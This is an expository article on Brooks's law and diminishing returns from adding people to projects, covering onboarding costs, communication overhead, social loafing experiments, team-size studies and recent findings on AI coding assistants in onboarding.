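# Coordination costs and diminishing returns from adding people to research projects

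## What Brooks's law says

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who ran one of the largest programming efforts of the 1960s at IBM, stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book of essays about the experience. The law applies only to people who join a project when it is already behind, though it is often stretched into a general warning that large teams get less done than small ones. Within that scope, it is stronger than the observation that a tenth team member helps less than the second did, because Brooks thought the extra people would do net harm to the schedule.

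### Origin and wording

Brooks's law came out of work on OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 family of computers. Brooks managed System/360 from 1961 to 1964 and its operating system from 1964 to 1965, according to a biography from the IEEE Computer Society. By his account, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including clerks, writers and machine operators, and the work took perhaps 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. OS/360 came out late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and performed poorly until several releases after the first. Brooks had found the hardware side of System/360 very different to manage, and after leaving IBM for the University of North Carolina he tried to work out why. He described the book as a belated answer to Tom Watson, IBM's chief executive, who had asked him why programming was so hard to manage.

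The law comes at the end of the book's second chapter, which is about projects that run out of calendar time. Brooks listed several causes, including optimism and weak methods of estimating. The last was that managers add people when they notice the schedule slipping, which he compared to putting out a fire with gasoline. The enlarged project slips again, the manager adds more people, and the cycle repeats. Brooks then stated the law, prefaced by "Oversimplifying outrageously": "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

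Brooks qualified the law from the start. He reviewed the book's claims for an anniversary edition, which lists them in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* (1995) and adds a retrospective chapter. In that chapter he again called the law "outrageously simplified", but stood by it as the "best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meaning the guess to start from before knowing the details of a case. He wanted it to stop managers from instinctively adding people to a late project.

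When the law appeared, its support was an experienced manager's argument. Brooks reasoned from general features of programming work and from a worked example with invented numbers, in which a manager adds two people to a three-person job that has slipped by a month. The chapter does not compare OS/360 teams that grew with teams that did not. The example was in print by 1972, since the book's notes credit a December 1972 article with improving on it. The trade magazine Datamation published the law itself in an extract, Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1974), shortly before the book came out. Measurements came later, mostly from other people.

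### The objection to the man-month

A man-month is the work one person does in one month. A manager who estimates a job at 12 man-months can staff it with three people for four months, four people for three months or, on paper, twelve people for one. Brooks granted that the wage bill depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but he argued that progress does not. He called the man-month a dangerous myth because it implies that people and months are interchangeable, which he thought was true only when workers can divide a task among themselves and do their parts without communicating.

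Brooks drew four graphs to show how far most work is from that condition. Each plots the time a task takes against the number of people on it.

Brooks gives reaping wheat and picking cotton as examples of perfectly divisible tasks. Twice as many workers finish in half the time, and none of them needs to know what the others are doing. In an indivisible task, each step has to wait for the one before, so adding people doesn't save any time. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought many software tasks were like this because debugging, or finding and fixing faults, has to proceed in sequence.

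Most cooperative work falls between tasks that divide perfectly and tasks that can't be divided at all. When people can divide a task but have to communicate about the parts, adding workers still shortens it, but doubling the team doesn't halve the time. Brooks divided the added work into training and communication. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work, so the training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. Communication can grow faster than the team does, because the number of pairs of people grows faster than the number of people.

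His last graph is for tasks in which every part affects many others. The schedule shortens at first as people are added, but beyond some team size each extra person lengthens it. Brooks placed software construction in this category. The law depends on this step, which is the least supported in the chapter. He wrote that the effort of communication "quickly dominates" the time saved by dividing the work, but he did not say at what team size this happens or how a manager would recognise it. A project could have all the costs he described and still finish sooner with more people.

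Brooks drew a practical rule from the four graphs. The number of months a project needs depends on its sequential steps, and the largest number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. A manager can therefore plan for fewer people and more months, though the product may be obsolete by the time it is finished, but cannot count on using more people to finish in fewer months.

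### Total, average and marginal output

Economists use three standard terms to distinguish a disappointing addition to a team from a harmful one. Total output is everything the team produces in a given period, average output is the total divided by the number of people, and marginal output is the change in the total when one more person joins.

Suppose three people produce 30 units of work a month and five people produce 40. The two extra people add an average of 5 units each, and average output per person falls from 10 units to 8. These are diminishing returns, where each added person raises the total by less than the one before. If the five people instead produced only 28 units, marginal output would be below zero. These are negative returns, and the team would have produced more without the two extra people. Average output falls in both cases, so lower output per person in larger teams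 is not enough to show whether returns are diminishing or negative.

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, the software engineer Steve McConnell (1999) used the same team sizes to make this point against careless uses of the law. He wrote that a 12-month project that starts with five people instead of three will be less productive per person but will still get more done in total. Brooks's argument does not contradict this.

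Brooks accepted that a large team of programmers, however wasteful, could finish a large project sooner than a handful of very good ones. He imagined giving the whole of OS/360 to a team of ten excellent people. He generously assumed that each would be seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that the team would gain another factor of seven from having less communication to do. Even then, the 5,000 man-years of work would take them about ten years (5,000 ÷ (10 × 7 × 7)), by which time the product might well be obsolete.

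In the 1995 edition, Brooks also made a weaker claim that is easy to mistake for the law. He wrote that adding people to a software project increases the total effort it needs, because dividing the work again is disruptive, newcomers need training and the team has to communicate more. A project that needs more effort can still finish sooner. If a job grows from 12 man-months to 20 while the team grows from three people to ten, it takes two months instead of four. In the same edition, Brooks reported that Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick had built a simulation model of software projects and concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always delay it. The added expense alone is not an instance of Brooks's law, which requires a delay.

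### The returns exponent

Researchers who measure how output changes with team size often summarise the relation with a single number, the returns exponent λ (the Greek letter lambda), in the formula

output = a × N^λ

where N is the number of people and a is the output of one person working alone. If λ is 1, output is proportional to headcount, as with Brooks's cotton pickers. If λ is 0, extra people add nothing, as with pregnancy. Values between 0 and 1 mean diminishing returns.

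If λ = 0.5, output is proportional to the square root of the number of people, so four times as many people produce twice the output. With a = 1, the values are as follows.

| People | Total output | Average output | Gain from one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If a job that takes one person 12 months takes four people six months, the work is done in half the time but the total effort doubles, from 12 man-months to 24. A manager might reasonably refuse that tradeoff, or accept it if the deadline matters enough.

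The last column of the table shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The slope of the curve is a × λ × N^(λ−1), which is positive for every team size as long as λ is above 0, so the curve flattens without ever turning down. A negative λ would not describe Brooks's last graph either, since output would then fall from the second person onwards. The formula cannot represent a team that gains from new members up to some size and loses from them afterwards. A study that fits this formula to its data and finds a λ of 0.5 or 0.8 therefore supports diminishing returns but not Brooks's law.

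It has not refuted the law either. Consider an invented team whose output is N − 0.05N², where each person contributes one unit of work minus a loss that grows with team size. Output peaks at ten people and falls to zero at twenty. A researcher who observed this team only at sizes one and four would calculate a λ of about 0.88 and see no sign of the peak. The exponent describes the range of sizes in the data, and detecting negative returns requires either an observation beyond the peak or a formula that allows for a peak.

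The exponent and the law also differ in how they treat time. The exponent usually comes from comparing groups of different sizes, whereas the law is about enlarging a group partway through its work. Five people who have settled into a project may well outproduce three every month. But if two of the five join near the end, they must first be trained and the work reorganised, and the benefit may come after the deadline. Adding people can therefore delay a project that a team of five would have finished sooner if all five had been there from the start.

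### The conditions attached to it

The law has three conditions: the project is late, it is a software project, and the new people join while it is under way. Each condition is open to some debate.

In Brooks's law, "later" has to mean later than the same project would have finished without the added people, and a single project can't provide that comparison. McConnell described a typical case in which a manager adds two people in the eleventh month of a 12-month project and moves the release to month 14, but the team ships in month 16 with much of the planned functionality missing. The developers blame Brooks's law. But nobody had a sound estimate of the work remaining in month 11, so nobody can tell whether the team would have finished in month 15 or month 20 without the additions. McConnell cited a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which the average business systems project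 overran its original schedule by 120 percent. When estimates are that poor, missing the revised date is weak evidence that the new people did any harm.

McConnell also took the law to apply only to a project's final phases, and not, for example, to adding two people at the end of the second month of a 12-month project. This limit comes more from McConnell than from Brooks, whose own example has a manager adding people halfway through a four-month plan. By 1995 their positions were closer than McConnell's title suggests. Brooks accepted the later modelling work's finding that adding people early is much safer than adding them late. McConnell agreed that every project reaches a point after which new staff are counterproductive, but thought it came later than the law implies. He also thought that badly tracked projects are usually much further from completion than their managers believe, which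 leaves time for newcomers to become useful.

Brooks's reasons depend on parts that affect one another and steps that must wait for other steps, neither of which is peculiar to software. In the magazine version of his retrospective, *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995), he noted that lawyers, doctors and psychologists wrote to him about the book, and he saw some truth in the view that it is mainly about how people make things in teams. Applying the law to research still takes care, because Brooks was writing about people who know what they have to build and when they have to deliver it, and a research group may know neither. His rule of thumb for scheduling gave a third of the time to planning, which he warned was barely enough for a solid specification and left no room for research or for exploring wholly new techniques.

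Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. People ask whether Brooks's law applies to it because the time available may be short, and hiring can make up for lost time only to the extent that researchers "stack". The AI researcher Nate Soares uses this word to mean that researchers can combine their work so that, say, four times as many finish in about a quarter of the time.

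## The time newcomers take to become productive

Training is the easiest burden in Brooks's argument to quantify. During ramp-up time, the period before newcomers are fully productive, someone who is already productive has to spend time teaching them. Whether a newcomer makes up for that time before the project ends depends on how much work is left when they arrive.

### What newcomers learn and who teaches them

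Newcomers are slowed mostly by having to learn the particular project, even when they are experienced programmers. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (2010), interviewed 18 developers and team leaders who had joined 18 ongoing projects at IBM, nearly all within the previous year. The researchers mostly chose experienced people, to separate learning a project from learning a profession or a company.

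These newcomers struggled most with the low-level design of individual components and their runtime behaviour, and had little trouble with programming languages and libraries. Most of their early tasks depended on these details, but teams often documented them least, so newcomers had to question colleagues, search for similar code and proceed by trial and error. Teams usually presented an overview of the architecture in the first days, but newcomers understood it only after exploring the code and asking questions. They also had to learn why the code was written as it was. One participant was working on a reported bug when a colleague explained that the behaviour was deliberate, because the feature had to comply with a standard.

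Much of this teaching falls to colleagues with their own work, and explaining a component takes time they could spend improving it. Some of the teaching takes little time. One newcomer told Dagenais and colleagues that half an hour on the team's development process at the start would have been easier than picking it up along the way. The interviews show what newcomers spend time on, but they don't measure how many weeks newcomers take to become productive.

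### The break-even point

Suppose a newcomer produces nothing for r months and then works as productively as everyone else. During those r months the newcomer also takes up a share m of one colleague's time. If one unit of output is what an experienced person does in a month, the team loses m × r units to training. With T months left when the newcomer joins, the newcomer produces T − r units. Joining pays only if T − r is greater than m × r, which gives

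T > (1 + m) × r

If a newcomer takes three months to become productive and uses a quarter of a colleague's time during those months, adding them breaks even when the project would otherwise need another 3.75 months. On a late project, the time still needed is longer than the time left before the deadline.

Team size affects how much the newcomer changes the finish date, although it doesn't appear in the formula. If a team of three has six months of work left, or 18 man-months, one such newcomer shortens the remaining time to about 5.4 months. If only three months are left, the newcomer lengthens it to about 3.2 months.

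That delay is small. The team loses at most the work its teachers would otherwise have done, so one newcomer can delay a team of k people by at most m × r ÷ k months. For the team of three, that is a quarter of a month, or about a week. Several newcomers at once multiply the loss, but a delay of many months must have another cause.

Most newcomers produce something while they learn. If they produce a share p of a veteran's output during ramp-up, the team gains from the first day when p is larger than m, and breaks even at (1 + m − p) × r when p is smaller. The share can also be negative. McConnell recalled new hires whose mistakes set a whole project back. At p = −0.25, the break-even point in the example rises from 3.75 months to 4.5.

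### Brooks's example

Brooks's own example supports his law less well than he thought. A manager estimates a job at 12 man-months and gives it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team takes two months to reach the first milestone. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine man-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two.

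One of the original three spends the third month training the two newcomers. The other two do two man-months of work, which leaves seven at the end of month 3. Five trained people would finish those in 1.4 months, at month 4.4. That misses the deadline, but the original three alone would have needed until month 5. Counting only the time lost to training, adding two people brings the finish forward by more than two weeks.

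Brooks nevertheless concluded that the product would be just as late as if the manager had added nobody. He relied on two costs that he did not quantify. The team loses some finished work when it divides a three-person job among five, and system testing takes longer. He wrote only that "substantially more than 7" man-months would remain at month 3. For five people to finish at month 5, ten would have to remain. The additions therefore make the project later only if re-dividing the work, extra testing and communication use up more than three man-months beyond the seven. That is a lot for a job this size, because the work left would have to grow from nine man-months to more than ten during a month in which two people were working on it full time. If the loss came as slower work instead, the five would have to work at less than 70 percent of normal speed for two months.

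McConnell objected that the example allows too much time for training. He called a month "absurdly conservative" and asked how three people could have done enough in two months to need a month to explain it. The result depends heavily on the training time. The table varies it and keeps the rest of the example the same, with one veteran teaching both newcomers full time. It leaves out the costs that Brooks did not quantify.

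| Length of training | Finish |
|---|---|
| Nobody added | Month 5.0 |
| Half a month | Month 4.1 |
| One month (Brooks's figure) | Month 4.4 |
| Two months | Month 5.0 |
| Three months | Month 5.6 |

If training takes more than two months, the new people delay the project even without the effects of extra communication and re-dividing the work. Brooks could have reached his conclusion from training alone if he had assumed that newcomers take longer to become productive, but McConnell's question would then be harder to answer.

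Brooks also considered a more pessimistic case, in which the whole estimate was half what it should have been. Then 18 man-months remain at month 2, and the manager adds six people. Brooks left the calculation to the reader, but he had no doubt that the product would be worse and would arrive later than if the original three had continued alone. Suppose that training the six occupies all three veterans for a month. Nine people then start on the 18 man-months at month 3 and finish at month 5, whereas the original three would finish at month 8. For the larger team to finish after month 8, the other costs would have to exceed 27 man-months, which is more than the whole job (24 man-months on the corrected estimate). Training can't account for a loss of that size, though Brooks may have had repeated rounds of hiring in mind.

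### How long ramp-up takes

Measured ramp-up times are mostly longer than Brooks's one month. In *Developer Fluency*, Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus (2010) tracked how many tasks developers completed per month as they spent longer on a project. The number levelled off within a few months on small and medium projects, but took up to 12 months to do so on large ones. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured.

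Setting r to 12 months in the break-even formula gives 15 months, which is too pessimistic, because these developers were completing tasks all along. To account for a gradual ramp-up, suppose a newcomer's output rises in a straight line from zero to a veteran's level over L months, and the newcomer takes a share m of a colleague's time throughout. After t months, the newcomer has done the equivalent of t² ÷ (2L) months of a veteran's work and used m × t months of the colleague's time. The two are equal at t = 2 × m × L, as long as m is no more than one half. With L = 12 and m = 0.25, the newcomer breaks even after six months, halfway through the ramp-up. A manager who assumes newcomers bring no benefit until they are fully productive will turn down some hires that would have helped.

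Adjusting task counts for difficulty matters more when a newcomer has to replace a veteran. After six months, a newcomer who closes as many tasks as the veterans may be closing the easy ones. That can still help a late project if the veterans would otherwise have to do those tasks.

Ramp-up time also limits how fast a project can grow. Brooks's notes include two estimates from experienced managers of the time. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought a large project could sustain staff growth of 30 percent a year, and that faster growth strained the informal ties through which people communicate. F. J. Corbató of MIT warned that a long project should expect 20 percent of its staff to leave each year, and their replacements need training too. At that rate, a project would need 20 newcomers a year to keep a staff of 100. If it lost 3.75 man-months per newcomer, it would lose 75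 man-months a year, or about 6 percent of its work. A shortage of teachers can also limit growth, and this could apply to alignment research if experienced mentors are scarce.

### Simulating a project that hires

The simulation by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick that Brooks cited tracks these costs through a whole project. It is a system dynamics model, a set of equations that calculate how quantities such as staff, progress and fatigue change over time and affect one another. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, a technical appendix to a later study that extended the model, describes how the original works.

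In the model, a manager divides the work remaining by the time remaining to find how many people the project needs. The manager weighs that number against the wish to keep the team stable, and hires no more people than the experienced staff can absorb. New hires can do half a task a day and veterans can do one, but veterans produce less while they train others. Communication and low motivation reduce everyone's output further. Early in a project, managers judge progress by the effort spent, and they can't see how much work the team has finished until near the end. They may therefore not notice a shortage of staff until it is late to hire.

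The break-even calculation helps explain why late additions always raised the cost in the simulation but did not always delay the finish. Newcomers are paid from the day they arrive, before they are fully productive. They delay the project only if their total contribution is still negative on the day the team would have finished without them, and those hired early have time to make up the initial loss. Brooks concluded from the model that new people always have an immediate negative effect, which takes weeks to make up. If newcomers work at half speed, the immediate effect is negative only when training and extra communication reduce the veterans' output by more than half a person's work for each newcomer.

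Abdel-Hamid later used the model in *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989) to simulate the staffing of a real project and test how far people and months were interchangeable. He also used it in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, where he found that the rates at which staff leave, arrive and settle in could raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. These figures include the effects of people leaving, so they are not estimates of the harm done by late hiring.

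The evidence behind the model is reasonable for a simulation. The model is based on interviews with project managers in five organisations and on published findings. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, the managers confirmed that its structure fitted their projects, and it reproduced familiar patterns such as the project that stays "90 percent complete" for months. Five case studies in other organisations followed. Such tests can show that simulated projects behave like real ones, but they cannot show how a particular late project would have gone without its new hires.

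The model also leaves out the effort of re-dividing the work, on which Brooks's example most depends. Brooks, who had often found re-dividing work difficult, pointed out this omission in 1995. He said the same of a simpler model by Richard Stutzke, which does include the time that mentors lose. Stutzke tested his model against a real project that had fallen behind schedule midway. The project's managers doubled the staff and met the original schedule. One success doesn't show how often this works, but it is a clear exception to the law as Brooks worded it.

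The later version of the model replaced the jump from half to full productivity with a learning curve, in which each doubling of the team's average experience raises productivity by 25 percent. New hires bring 0.2 years of relevant experience, against a reference level of 1.5 years, so a team made up entirely of new hires would start at about 52 percent of the reference productivity. Whenever the team moves from one part of the product to the next, it loses half of the experience it gained on the finished part. If that assumption is roughly right, the start of a new part is a good time to add people, because the gap between newcomers and veterans is narrowest then.

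### Whether AI assistants shorten onboarding

AI assistants could change both numbers in the break-even formula, because a newcomer who can ask an assistant how a component works may become productive sooner and interrupt colleagues less. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newcomers do start faster with AI assistants, but they mostly measure early tasks, which are only the beginning of ramp-up.

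In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on how AI assistance affects code maintenance, the median time to finish the first task was 30.7 percent shorter for participants who used assistants. Many participants had found the unfamiliar technology and its setup difficult, and *Echoes of AI* reports that the assistants made those first steps easier. The gain is for a single task, though, and Dagenais and colleagues had found that unfamiliar technology was among the easier things for newcomers to learn.

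The largest effect comes from a company's figures on its own developers. *EngThrive* (2026) reports that an AI onboarding tool called FirstMate cut the time to a new hire's first pull request, or proposed change to the shared code, by 65 percent. The tool set up the programming environment, found documentation and gave new hires a first orientation in the code, tasks that had previously held them up for days or weeks. New hires take months to become productive, so removing most of this delay would shorten that period by less than half.

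A faster first contribution may have lasting benefits, though. *EngThrive* also describes an organisation of about 4,000 developers that gave new hires a deliberately trivial first change. Their time to a first pull request fell by 30 percent, and over their first 12 months they made 23 percent more pull requests than a control group. Participants said in interviews that the first change had taught them the tools, the process and the team's vocabulary. This gain came from the choice of task and needed no AI. However, pull requests, like tasks, vary widely in difficulty, so counting them is an imperfect measure of productivity.

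Trials of AI assistants that compare junior and senior developers are less direct evidence, because a junior developer isn't necessarily new to a project and a senior one may be. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm. Productivity rose by 26 percent on average, but the gains were mostly among junior developers, while seniors who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) cites gains of 21 to 40 percent for juniors and 7 to 16 percent for seniors. If assistants help newcomers as they help juniors, they narrow the productivity gap between newcomers and established team members.

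A trial with experienced open-source developers separates the two better, because they worked in repositories they already knew. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that each of them received basic training in an AI coding tool. According to *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), the developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. The tools date from early 2025, so the size of the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current ones. The trial also included no newcomers, so it can't show that people who don't know a repository gain more from AI.

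*LACY* (2026), which presents a tool for guiding newcomers through code, cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI tools gave expert-level insights 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for less experienced ones. *LACY* takes this to mean that AI helps people who already know the code more than those who have to learn it. The comparison doesn't establish that, because experienced people would probably do better without AI as well. To tell who benefits more, researchers would need to know how both groups perform without the tools. *LACY* is more convincing in its criticism of earlier onboarding assistants, which answer questions but do not lead newcomers through the code in a sensible order. Newcomers often don't know what to ask. AI agents that start with a shared record of the project may avoid part of this problem.

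The effect on the colleagues who teach newcomers is harder to judge. An AI assistant that answers a newcomer's questions saves a colleague's time, but the colleague may then spend that time reviewing the newcomer's code. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), an interview study of 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon, a senior manager complained that junior developers' code was often optimised for the wrong things, so others had to spend time fixing it. Another participant wondered how thoroughly juniors were testing their work. These are two people's impressions, and juniors also wrote flawed code before AI assistants existed.

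If the time colleagues spend on a newcomer does shift from training to review, it may continue after the ramp-up. Suppose an assistant shortens the ramp-up from three months to two, while training still takes a quarter of a colleague's time. The break-even point then falls from 3.75 months to 2.5. If reviewing and fixing the newcomer's code also takes a tenth of a colleague's time indefinitely after the ramp-up, the break-even point rises only to about 2.6 months, but from then on the newcomer adds 0.9 of a person's work each month instead of a full person's.

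## Communication and lost effort in larger teams

Newcomers stop needing training once they know the project, but a larger team needs more communication for as long as it exists. Brooks's argument depends on this extra communication, which he did not quantify. Groups can also lose output because people may try less hard when others share the task.

### Counting pairs

In a team of n people, each person has n − 1 colleagues. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

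n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form 3 pairs, five form 10, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Brooks used this formula for tasks in which each part has to be coordinated separately with every other part.

The formula counts the channels people could use, but in most teams many pairs have little reason to talk. It also doesn't measure the time people spend on each channel. If twenty people each have a half-hour conversation with every colleague once a week, they use 190 person-hours, or nearly a quarter of the team's working time. If they instead hold a one-hour meeting where each person speaks for three minutes, they use 20 person-hours and everyone still hears from everyone else.

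### When communication outweighs an extra person

The pair count leads to negative returns only with a further assumption about time. Suppose each colleague takes up a fixed share c of a person's working time, and the rest is productive. Then

output = N × (1 − c(N − 1))

where one unit is what a person produces alone. Someone who joins a team of N people contributes 1 − cN units of work and takes cN units from the others, so the net gain is 1 − 2cN. It turns negative once N is larger than 1 ÷ (2c).

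The table uses c = 0.03, which is a little over an hour per colleague in a 40-hour week.

| People | Time spent on communication | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 27% | 7.3 |
| 17 | 48% | 8.8 |
| 20 | 57% | 8.6 |
| 30 | 87% | 3.9 |

Output peaks at 17 people, who do the work of about 9. A team of 30 does the work of about 4, less than a team of 5 would do.

The position of the peak depends almost entirely on c. At c = 0.01 it moves to about 50 people. The one-hour meeting takes up three minutes of each person's time per colleague, which puts the peak at about 400. However, c would probably not stay fixed as a team grows. At the peak, people spend about half their time communicating, and most teams would probably change how they work before then. If everyone limits communication to a fifth of their time whatever the size of the team, output is 0.8N and there is no peak.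 That limit may lead to mistakes and misunderstandings, which this model leaves out.

Teams can also cut the number of pairs that need to talk. If twenty people split into five teams of four and only the team leads talk across teams, each team has 6 pairs and the five leads form another 10, which makes 40 pairs instead of 190. At c = 0.03, the twenty people do the work of 17.6 people instead of 8.6. The leads do more of the communicating, since each has seven contacts and everyone else has three.

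This works only if the project is modular enough that people in different teams rarely need each other. When they do, a question has to pass through two leads and back. *Funding Team Science*, a science policy report, describes a funder who can afford either one team of 15 or three teams of five, with the same proposed science either way. The single team has 105 pairs of people, and the three small teams have 30 in total. At c = 0.03, the large team does the work of 8.7 people and the small teams together do the work of 13.2. But the pair count doesn't include what the small teams lose by not knowing about each other's work.

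### Pulling ropes and shouting

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured lost output in groups in the 1880s. Psychologists knew his results only from a short German summary published in 1927 until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. Ringelmann mainly wanted to compare methods of pushing and pulling loads, and he compared individuals with groups only as a side question.

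*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the figures from the German summary. One man pulled a rope with an average force of 63 kg, three men together pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg. Two men pulled with 93 percent of the sum of their individual forces, three with 85 percent and eight with only 49 percent. Psychologists call this fall in output per person the Ringelmann effect. The total force still rose with each larger group, so these are diminishing returns.

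The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could produce in principle and what it does produce. He distinguished coordination loss, as when people pull at different moments, from loss of motivation. He noticed that Ringelmann's losses were proportional to the number of pairs. Two men lost 0.14 of one man's pull, three lost 0.45 and eight lost 4.08, which is about 0.15 per pair in each case.

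Ringelmann's figures for three group sizes therefore fit the model above almost perfectly, with c at about 0.073. But with that value, the model absurdly predicts that total force peaks at seven people and falls to zero by fifteen, so it can't be relied on for larger groups.

A more careful experiment did not reproduce the steady decline. In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) tested 102 male students in 17 groups of six, with footrests to stop them slipping and a frame to hold the rope taut. Pairs pulled at 91 percent of their individual strength, threes at 82 percent and sixes at 78 percent. The model fitted to Ringelmann's data predicts 64 percent for six people. The differences between groups of three and six were too small to distinguish from chance.

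Ingham and colleagues then used sham groups to separate the effects of motivation and coordination. They blindfolded 36 students, put each at the front of the rope and had up to five assistants stand behind, swaying the rope and grunting without pulling. Each student was pulling alone, so poor coordination could not reduce the force. Students pulled at 85 percent of their solo strength when they believed they were in a group of three, and at 86 percent in a supposed group of six. The loss was 14 percent in sham groups of six and 22 percent in real ones, which suggests that reduced effort caused most of the decline in real groups. However, Ingham and colleagues warned against a strict comparison because the procedures differed slightly.

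Latane and colleagues saw another possible explanation. The students who weren't pulling watched, so someone pulling alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it. The researchers therefore kept the audience constant in an experiment on shouting. Six groups of six male students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of other people shouting, so they could not tell whether anyone was shouting with them.

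In real groups of six, the students produced 36 percent of the sound pressure expected from their solo shouts. When they shouted alone but believed five others were shouting too, they produced 74 percent. Latane and colleagues attributed about half the total loss to coordination and half to reduced effort, which they named "social loafing". The coordination loss included sound waves cancelling each other out, and the students didn't have to explain anything to each other, so it is a poor guide to how much time a team spends keeping its work consistent.

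The estimate of loafing is more useful. Latane and colleagues found that effort per person in the sham groups fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.14, so total effort grew roughly as N^0.86. Loafing on that scale produces only mildly diminishing returns. One explanation they offered was that nobody could tell who had contributed what. If so, people should loaf less when others can see and reward their individual contributions.

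### A larger team on a more complex task

Mapping a disaster from social media posts is more like research than pulling a rope is, because people have to search, judge and reconcile conflicting information. For *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned them to teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each of the 47 teams had an hour to map the damage from a typhoon in the Philippines, using 1,567 tweets about it. Team members could chat, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

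Mao and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1, based on both missed and false events. Scores rose with the total hours worked, up to the largest teams. This happened even though the workers were inexperienced and had no appointed leader, which made negative returns more likely. Many people in the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and wrongly claimed that smaller teams would have done better. Gains appeared to shrink as teams grew, but the evidence was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't test Brooks's law itself, because nobody joined a team that had fallen behind.

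Mao and colleagues pointed out that any team probably maps the obvious events first, which leaves harder ones for the extra people, so some of the shrinking gains may have had nothing to do with teamwork.

In the largest teams, each person put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone. They also spent about half as much time classifying events, which took some thought, and more time dismissing irrelevant tweets, which took a click. Pay depended partly on each person's own active time, and the workers knew the researchers were monitoring them, so making contributions visible did not prevent the drop. Mao and colleagues interpreted this as social loafing. Alternatively, there may have been too few events to classify, since the researchers could confirm only 49 distinct ones, fewer than two for each member of a team of 32.

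Mao and colleagues measured the benefit of working together by combining the reports of people who had worked alone and scoring the result as if a team had produced it. Small teams generally did worse than the combined work of the same number of individuals. Teams of 16 and 32 did better, with an average score of 0.535 against 0.348 for combinations of 16 to 18 individuals. The scores for combined individual work peaked at about eight person-hours and then fell, because each extra person added errors that nobody removed without communication.

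The comparison somewhat favors the large teams. Half of them nominally had 32 members, whereas only 18 people had worked alone, and an editor could have removed some errors from the combined reports. But the best large team had 16 members, and it still beat the best-scoring size of combined group.

People who plan projects may make the opposite mistake from the workers who complained. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) found that people underestimate how much efficiency falls as teams grow, a error they call *The team scaling fallacy* in their paper's title. In one experiment, teams assembled 50 Lego pieces into a human figure. A blog summary, *Small teams are quick & more productive* (2023), gives average times of 36 minutes for teams of two and 52 minutes for teams of four. If these are elapsed times, the two extra people made the job slower. If they are total minutes of labour across the team,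 teams of two finished in 18 minutes and teams of four in 13, so the extra people sped up the job but with diminishing returns. The paper's subtitle, which refers to declining efficiency, fits the second reading better.

### How the task changes the result

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied the difficulty of a single kind of task. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers randomly assigned 828 people to work alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat, and analysed 196 groups and 234 individuals. They compared each group with one member of a "nominal group" of three people who had worked separately.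 Depending on the comparison, this member was chosen at random or had the best score, speed or efficiency on earlier tasks.

On the simplest tasks, groups took longer than an average person working alone. On the most complex tasks, they were as fast as the fastest individuals and had a higher score per minute than the most efficient individuals. Across all levels of difficulty, groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual but slightly lower than the highest-scoring individual.

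Timestamps on every action helped explain the pattern. Groups kept exploring for longer after finding their best solution and took longer to agree that they had finished. These delays were about the same at every level of difficulty, but the time groups saved by finding their best solution sooner grew with difficulty and exceeded the delays on the hardest tasks. About 14 percent of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggested that a leader with the authority to end the discussion might reduce the delay.

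This experiment measures efficiency as score per minute of elapsed time, regardless of how many people are working. A group of three that finishes as quickly as one good individual has used three times as much labour, so even the favourable result shows steeply diminishing returns. A manager with three such problems would probably do better to give one to each person, but might prefer the group for a single urgent problem. On the simplest tasks, the extra people made the work take longer, though groups scored slightly higher than an average individual.

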